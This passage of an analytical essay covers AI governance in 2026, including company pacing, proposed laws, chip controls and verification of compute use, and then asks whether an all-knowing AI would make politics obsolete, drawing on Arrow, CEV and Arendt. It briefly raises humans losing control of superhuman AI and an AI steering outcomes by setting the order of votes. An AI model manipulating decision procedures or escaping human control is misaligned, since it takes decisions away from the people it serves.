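But the model measures only time. Anthropic said it wanted the six weeks mainly to protect its AI's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and to improve the AI's alignment. If better security keeps a foreign government from stealing the weights, the delay will have mattered even though the dates in the table stay the same. Outsiders can't yet know whether it will prevent such a theft.

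In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days almost too inadequate for words. He compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. If AI needed six more generations of Claude to reach a dangerous level, waiting 14 days for each would add up to 12 weeks. Whether that is too little depends on where the edge is. Häggström doesn't claim to know, but he argues that a driver who can't see the edge should stop.

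### A law that would bind every company

A law could remove the disadvantage of slowing down alone, at least among American companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines one. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. Companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait considerably. The government could also block a release or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk.

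Mowshowitz (2026) quotes two further conditions in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*: states should be free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and obeying the law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes through carelessness.

In effect, the law would give the government an orderly version of the power it used in June. Political disagreement over such decisions would remain. Lifland supports the power to block models but thinks officials will still have to make disputed judgements, because the science of assessing these risks is too immature. Somebody would have to decide how much danger the public should accept in return for benefits such as faster medical research.

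On the day Amodei published the essay, other companies also asked for limits. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. A company would have to prove its safeguards before crossing the next threshold. Altman and Brockman warned that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it was far beyond their understanding. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

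Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the law to protect themselves from competition. He argued that big laboratories could afford the fixed costs of assessments and audits, especially if they sold a single family of models, but the many small firms that adapt models for particular businesses could not.

If compliance cost $20 million a year, a company that earns $10 billion would spend 0.2% of its income on it, but a company that earns $10 million would go bankrupt. A law could therefore hurt small companies far more than large ones, but only if it covers them. Amodei's proposals are about frontier models and frontier companies, so a firm that adapts an older model to read invoices could be exempt. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates also worry about small models, which users can download and strip of their safeguards. If Congress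 extended the law to these models, Sacks's objection would be much stronger.

President Trump has sent mixed signals. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (November 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that his government opposed any robust regulation, according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026). The two statements are compatible if he accepts voluntary measures or narrow rules. Neither suggests that he would sign a law like Amodei's.

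At the beginning of December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement. Congress could pass a law to slow or redirect AI but has not. Lotz expects the balance of power in Washington to shift soon, with growing calls for restrictions on AI, so this may change in 2027.

### Chips, weapons and China's planned law

Governments have been more willing to slow their rivals' AI development than their own. The United States had already restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent them in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for such chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026).

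One of those companies is Moonshot, a leading Chinese AI developer. According to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026), Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access completely. That would be a far larger effect than any company has achieved by restraining itself. But this forecast was made when the rule was new, and the actual effect depends heavily on how many licences the government grants. The rule also wasn't meant to slow AI everywhere, and it could make American companies feel safe enough to continue at full speed.

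It could also have the opposite effect, because a country with a longer lead can wait with less risk of being overtaken. Amodei supports tighter controls on chips and says American companies can take reasonable precautions without losing their advantage. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China.

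We can combine this estimate with Larsen and Dean's proposal. If China has one unit of AI computing and spends 64% of it on capabilities research, it uses 0.64 units on that research. If the United States has nine units and spends only 15%, it uses 1.35, about twice as much. The comparison is crude because American computing is split among several rival companies, and Parrack considers the possibility that China would pool its resources while the United States could not. Even so, the figures suggest that American companies could slow down considerably before China had more computing to spend on research than they did.

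International rules are much further off. On 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a United Nations conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text, and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States wanted a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. Nobody has yet gained the power to stop such weapons, so armies can keep developing them during the negotiations. A weapon that several armies already rely on will be harder to ban.

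*China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (November 2026), from the Chinese news site ifeng, reports that China's economic planning agency announced on 3 November that the country would speed up its AI legislation and set safety standards covering AI systems from development to retirement. China's government has great power over its companies, so it could probably enforce such a law if it wanted to. The announcement weakens the claim that China would reject all regulation while others hold back, but it does not show that the government intends to slow the country's most advanced models, since safety standards can also help companies sell more AI. Amodei welcomed a hotline that the White House has set up with China for reporting AI incidents, which is useful in an emergency but does not limit what either side may build.

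### Whether competition defeats restraint

The events of 2026 may show that competition makes serious restraint impossible, so companies and governments can take only symbolic steps. But they also fit the explanation that hardly anyone has tried serious restraint.

There is some evidence that competition prevents AI companies from slowing down alone. More than a thousand of their employees said so, and they are well placed to know. The heads of the leading companies endorsed a slower pace in September, but by November the longest delay any of them had announced was six weeks. Amodei still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first.

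Yet the restraint so far has been too mild to have provoked much competitive pressure, and investors did not obviously punish it. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after it announced the delay and the 14-day wait, according to Reuters, as quoted in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially for a company that had gone public less than two weeks earlier, and investors might react differently to a year's delay. Amodei also argues that companies compete for staff by being responsible. He says that when recruits cite a safety practice as their reason for choosing Anthropic, other companies soon take more interest in it.

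*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that a slowdown in one country might also slow its rivals. Chinese companies train some of their models on the output of American ones, a method called distillation, and could also steal American methods. If American models improved more slowly, there would be less to copy. The Soviet biological weapons programme, by contrast, could continue without American help. The effect of an American slowdown on China would weaken as Chinese companies caught up and had to make their own discoveries.

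To tell the two explanations apart, somebody would have to try a restriction that delays companies by months rather than days, and outsiders would have to be able to check whether companies comply. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) suggests that companies regularly report how they use their computing and that independent auditors verify the reports. Without such checks, a company could obey a waiting period on the chips that inspectors know about and break it on others. Governments had a similar problem in the early 1960s, when they could not reliably tell from a distance whether a tremor was a small underground nuclear test or an earthquake.

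Suppose Congress limited capabilities research to 15% of each large company's computing for a year and had auditors check compliance. If American models improved much more slowly while Chinese models stayed 6 to 12 months behind, that would be strong evidence that restraint had barely been tried before. If Chinese companies overtook American ones and Congress therefore repealed the limit, it would have failed because of competition. If American companies kept up their pace by moving their research abroad or hiding it, the law would have failed before foreign competition had much chance to matter.

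Some evidence should come around January, when Anthropic plans to begin pretraining. The independent evaluators working inside the company may be able to say by then whether it has reached its own security standard. If it hasn't, and Anthropic waits, a company will have accepted an open-ended delay for safety. If Anthropic begins anyway because OpenAI or Google is about to release something better, competition will have overridden a decision that people had already made.

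Congress might also do nothing for years. If the United States kept close to a ninefold advantage in computing during that time, its inaction would be weak evidence that competition had made politics powerless. A government that far ahead has room to slow down, so continuing at full speed is largely its own choice, and voters can hold it responsible.

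## What would be left for politics to decide if AI knew every fact

Voters might not want responsibility for political decisions if AI could make better ones than anyone they elect. The technocrats Robert Putnam studied believed that most conflicts come from misinformation. To test that belief fairly, suppose an AI knows every fact, including what each policy would do to each person and what everybody wants. Suppose also that it never lies and everyone believes it. If people would still need politics then, an AI that knew less could not make politics obsolete.

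### Three groups and one surplus

A country has a budget surplus of $30 billion, which it can spend on health care, tax cuts or the climate. The AI has told everyone how many patients the money would save, how much each household would gain and how much warming it would prevent, and nobody disputes the figures. But the citizens fall into three equal groups, and each ranks the options differently.

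| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Health care | Tax cuts | Climate |
| Group 2 | Tax cuts | Climate | Health care |
| Group 3 | Climate | Health care | Tax cuts |

Health care beats tax cuts by two groups to one, because groups 1 and 3 prefer it. Tax cuts beat the climate by two to one, because groups 1 and 2 prefer them. But the climate beats health care by two to one, because groups 2 and 3 prefer it. Whatever the government chooses, two thirds of the citizens would rather have one of the other options. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described this voting paradox in 1785.

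The government could choose between health care, tax cuts and the climate by holding two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining option. If it starts with health care against tax cuts, the climate wins in the end. If it starts with tax cuts against the climate, health care wins, and if it starts with the climate against health care, tax cuts win. An AI that set the order of the votes could therefore choose the result without misleading anybody.

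Dividing the money does not produce a stable result if each group cares only about its favourite use. Starting from $10 billion for each use, groups 1 and 2 could vote to give health care and tax cuts $15 billion each and the climate nothing. Group 3 could then offer group 2 $20 billion for tax cuts, with $10 billion for the climate and nothing for health care. Both would gain, and group 1 would then look for a partner. Two groups can always improve on a division by taking the third group's share.

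### What Arrow proved

The fault might lie with majority voting, in which case a cleverer procedure could fix it. The American economist Kenneth Arrow, while still a graduate student, asked what any procedure for turning people's rankings into a single social ranking could achieve. In plain words, the conditions he set, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains them, are these:

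- The procedure works for any rankings that people might have.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, that option ranks higher.
- There is no person whose preferences always prevail, whatever everyone else wants.
- The order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that when there are more than two options, no procedure meets all of these conditions.

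A points system shows what the last condition rules out. Suppose each group's first choice earns three points, its second two and its third one. In the surplus example, every option gets six points. Now suppose group 1 comes to prefer the climate to tax cuts but still puts health care first. The climate now beats health care by seven points to six, even though no group has changed how it ranks those two. Voters can exploit this by lying about their rankings. Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed such a system in the eighteenth century, is said to have replied to this objection that he intended it for honest people. An AI that knew what everyone really wanted would at least solve the problem of lying.

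An AI that knew everyone's preferences would also escape Arrow's theorem. Arrow wanted a procedure that people could adopt before they knew one another's preferences, so it had to work for every possible combination of them. The AI would have to rank the options for only the actual combination, an approach the economist Paul Samuelson defended. But escaping the theorem would not determine which ranking the AI should choose. If it put health care first, two thirds of the citizens could still prefer another option.

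Not every disagreement produces a cycle. Duncan Black, a Scottish economist, showed in 1948 that majority voting works well when the options lie along one line, such as from cheap to expensive, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. With an odd number of voters, the middle voter's favourite then beats every other option. There is some evidence that discussion moves people towards this pattern, so an AI that helped citizens talk to one another might make votes more decisive. But a majority with consistent preferences can still want to take everything from a minority, so anyone who thinks the majority should not always get its way needs a principle besides majority rule.

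### When AI can measure welfare

Preference rankings leave out a lot, including how well off each person is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Peter, who is very rich, and Paul, who is very poor. Paul wants some of Peter's money, and Peter wants to keep it. If Peter were poor and Paul rich, their preferences about the transfer would be the same, but it would now take from a poor man to enrich a rich one. A procedure that considers only preferences has to treat the two cases alike.

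Arrow had left out the strength of people's preferences because he thought it made no sense to add one person's satisfaction to another's. The Indian economist Amartya Sen later showed that measuring strength does not avoid an impossibility result unless strengths can also be compared between people. Suppose the AI can do both, and it calculates the welfare that two policies would give to three people.

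| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Total | Worst off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| Policy B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 |

Utilitarians, who add up everyone's welfare, choose policy A. People who give priority to the worst off choose policy B, as a simple version of the American philosopher John Rawls's difference principle would require. Both groups agree about every number in the table, so further measurement would not resolve their disagreement.

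An economist might suggest choosing policy A and having the first person compensate the others, so that everyone ends up with four. This could work if the welfare comes from money, but not if the first person's ten units come from being cured of an illness, because she cannot hand over part of a cure. Even where compensation is possible, she may say that she earned what she has, and somebody must decide whether she has to give it up.

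Few people would follow either rule in every case. If policy A gave the three people 10, 0 and 0, its total would still be higher than policy B's, but many utilitarians would hesitate to leave two people with nothing. If policy A gave them 1,000, 2.9 and 2.9, the rule of helping the worst off would still favour policy B, even though the worst off would gain only a tenth of a unit. Most people want some mixture of the two rules, but they disagree about how much weight to give each.

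People also care about things other than welfare. *Two Concepts of Liberty* (Berlin, 1969) argues that a society which gives up some freedom for the sake of equality has lost freedom, even if the exchange was worth it. An AI could report exactly how much of each the society would have, but it could not work out from those figures how much equality justifies the loss of freedom.

In the Cambridge dissertation *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being*, Hecker (2018) similarly argues that research on threats to human survival treats the future as a technological optimisation problem, and that people cannot learn what to value from a list of what technology makes possible. This criticism seems too strong where the aim is to prevent extinction, since people can agree that extinction would be bad without agreeing on much else. It is more convincing about the choice between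 futures in which everyone survives.

An AI that knew every fact of this kind would therefore still need a principle for ranking the outcomes. Sætra's condition that people set the goals would matter as much as before, and Greven's observation that no technology has ended conflict over values would hold for this one too. Three serious replies each try to find such a principle or to do without one.

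### What people would want after reflection

AI might work out which principle people would agree on if they thought about it properly. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should start from what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster", had grown up further together and were more like the people we wish we were. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and wants to help Fred will not just hand him box A.

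The AI would extend this reasoning to everyone and act where people's improved wishes agree. Unlike in a majority vote, the strength and clarity of a wish would also count. Yudkowsky wrote that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%. He also wanted the AI to require more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it.

More knowledge would settle some political disputes. If group 2 prefers tax cuts only because it distrusts hospitals, and learning more would remove that distrust, its ranking might change and the cycle might disappear. But in the example, everyone already knows the facts. More thought might bring the groups closer together or make each surer of what it values.

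Where people would still disagree, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to "leave options open, waiting for our decision". Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, uses pizza as an example. The AI should stop a rogue machine from killing people, because nearly everyone would want that, but it should leave pizza toppings alone, because people would not agree on the best ones. That is sensible for pizza because everyone can order a different one. But somebody has to decide on a climate policy, because a country has only one. Somebody also has to decide what to do with the surplus, because if the AI leaves it alone, the money stays in the bank, which all three groups may like least.

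Arbital also considers two people who want different juices but can get only one kind. If no juice suits both, it suggests choosing one that one person likes and the other does not much mind, and flipping a coin or something similar to decide who wins. Although a coin flip is a fair way to choose a juice, whether a country should choose between hospitals and the climate at random is a political question.

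An AI that knew everyone's wishes perfectly could still produce a terrible result if its designers picked the wrong rule for combining them. Under one rule, which Bostrom suggested for a different problem, delegates for each view bargain, and if they fail to agree, a delegate chosen at random decides everything. Suppose 99% of people want a world worth 1 to everyone, and 1% want a world worth −100 to everyone but themselves. For someone in the 99%, the random choice has an expected value of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. Their delegates would therefore rather accept a world worth nothing to them than take the risk, and the 1% could demand almost everything in return for doing no harm. Thomas Cederborg raised this objection, and Yudkowsky accepted it in a note added to the Arbital page in 2023.

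Yudkowsky acknowledged such choices from the beginning, writing that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". He admitted that if 80% of people turned out to be selfish even after reflection, they might vote to exclude the other 20%. He thought it quite unlikely that there was a grand theory of morality for everyone to discover, so people would have to find the answer "the hard way, by making the decision".

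He did not expect his proposal to end politics, either. He saw it as a breathing space in which humanity could grow up, after which people would vote directly. He also thought nobody should believe a politician who claims, over Fred's own protests, to know what Fred really wants. An AI might have a much better claim to know, but Fred would still have to live with the result as the person he is now.

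### What abundance could and could not settle

AI might instead make people so rich that they have nothing to quarrel about. This would solve the surplus problem, because a country with enough money could improve its hospitals, cut taxes and protect the climate. It could also save the farming valley from the dam, since a city with very cheap energy could desalinate seawater instead. Much of politics is about money, and people would have far less to argue about if nobody lacked food, medicine or housing.

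Some goods would stay scarce, however. Suppose a lake has room for 200 houses and 10,000 families want one. If AI makes every family ten times richer, they can all bid ten times as much, and the same 200 families get the houses. The government could hold a lottery instead, or keep the shore as a public park, but it would have to choose. Similarly, once the city no longer needed the water, some people would want to let the forest return to the farmers' valley and others would want to build there.

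Status is scarce because only ten people in a hundred can be in the top ten, however well the other ninety live. People can reduce this problem by caring about different things, so that one is proud of her garden and another of his chess. That does not work for positions that carry authority over everyone, such as a seat on the highest court.

Many disputes are about what people should be allowed to do rather than how resources are shared. Making embryo gene editing free would not change the minds of people who oppose it. Convincing simulations might separate people who cannot agree by letting everyone live in a world they choose. But children do not choose the world they are born into, and Yudkowsky, who considered giving each person an individual wish, pointed out that somebody must first decide who counts as an individual. He also imagined a rule that lets people do anything they like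 with their own computers, including creating conscious beings and torturing them. Others would want to forbid this even if it did them no harm, and they would need a way to make the ban binding.

### If there are moral facts

The most fundamental objection is that "every fact" should include moral facts. Many philosophers think some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. If they are right, an all-knowing AI would know whether to maximize total welfare or help the worst off, and the choice between the two policies in the table would have a correct answer.

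How much would be left to decide depends largely on what moral facts are. Arbital describes a theory on which "right" means, roughly, what an improved version of the speaker would want. On that theory, the AI could know every moral fact and still find that improved versions of Alice and Bob want different things. Moral facts would settle political disagreements only if they were the same for everyone and precise enough to determine which policy is right. It might be wrong for a government to let people starve, for example, but permissible for it to build either a library or a park.

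People would also have to accept what the AI told them. A computer can check a proof line by line, and the police can count road deaths, but nobody has a comparable test for a claim about justice. In *Truth and Politics*, the political theorist Hannah Arendt argued that a philosophical truth changes when it enters politics. If it prevails because most people agree with it, its authority comes from their agreement, and they may change their minds. Her example is the American Declaration of Independence, in which Thomas Jefferson tried to put human equality beyond dispute by calling it self-evident. But he wrote "We hold these truths to be self-evident", and Arendt thought that by saying "We hold" he conceded that equality needs people's consent.

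If the truth prevails by force, the result is what she called a tyranny of truth, which is as tyrannical as any other kind. A believer in moral facts can correctly answer that this shows only how hard it is to persuade people, and that a majority which rejects the truth is still wrong. If everyone came to see the same detailed moral truth and stopped disagreeing, politics would be unnecessary. This is the only reply that could succeed completely, but it requires much more than a well-informed AI. Until everyone agreed, people would still need a way to make decisions that bind those who were not convinced.

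### Politics as something people do together

Arendt thought politics was valuable in itself. If it were only a way of reaching decisions, a better way might replace it. She distinguished three kinds of activity. Labour keeps people alive, work produces lasting things, and action takes place directly between people and is possible because they are many and all different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hannah Arendt* identifies the guiding question of her work as how people can live together in a common world. AI could do all the labour and work without answering that question.

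Arendt wrote that debate is "the very essence of political life". She thought people form political opinions by looking at an issue from the positions of others who are absent, without adopting their views or counting how many people hold them. A man who wants a tax cut might imagine waiting for an operation, or farming land that floods every spring, and then decide what he thinks. An AI could tell him exactly what the patient and the farmer want. If it also told him what to conclude, he would be informed but would not have made a judgement. Arendt thought people value equality because they prefer "the joys and gratifications of free company" to ruling over others. Receiving instructions from an AI, even correct ones, would not give them that company.

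People in urgent need might reasonably put relief before political debate. Berlin, a defender of liberty, wrote that an Egyptian peasant needs clothes or medicine before, and more than, personal liberty. If AI could end a famine this month and a free debate would take a year, few people would choose the debate. Abundance might end disputes over who gets what, but it would also strengthen Arendt's argument for valuing politics for its own sake, because everyone would have enough to live on. Her argument doesn't mean that everyone must take part, since many people find politics unpleasant.

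But the activity Arendt valued has to be able to change something. If citizens debated how to spend the surplus, but AI spent it the same way whatever they concluded, they might enjoy the company and become better at seeing one another's point of view, but they would not be governing themselves.

People who need politics can be denied it. The subjects of colonial empires disagreed about values and about who should get what as much as anyone else, and their rulers often decided without asking them. An all-knowing AI, or the people who own it, could likewise adopt the rule of adding up welfare and put policy A into effect. The two people left with one unit each would have good reason to object, and no fact could prove them wrong. Whether their objection mattered would depend on who controlled the AI, the money and the police.
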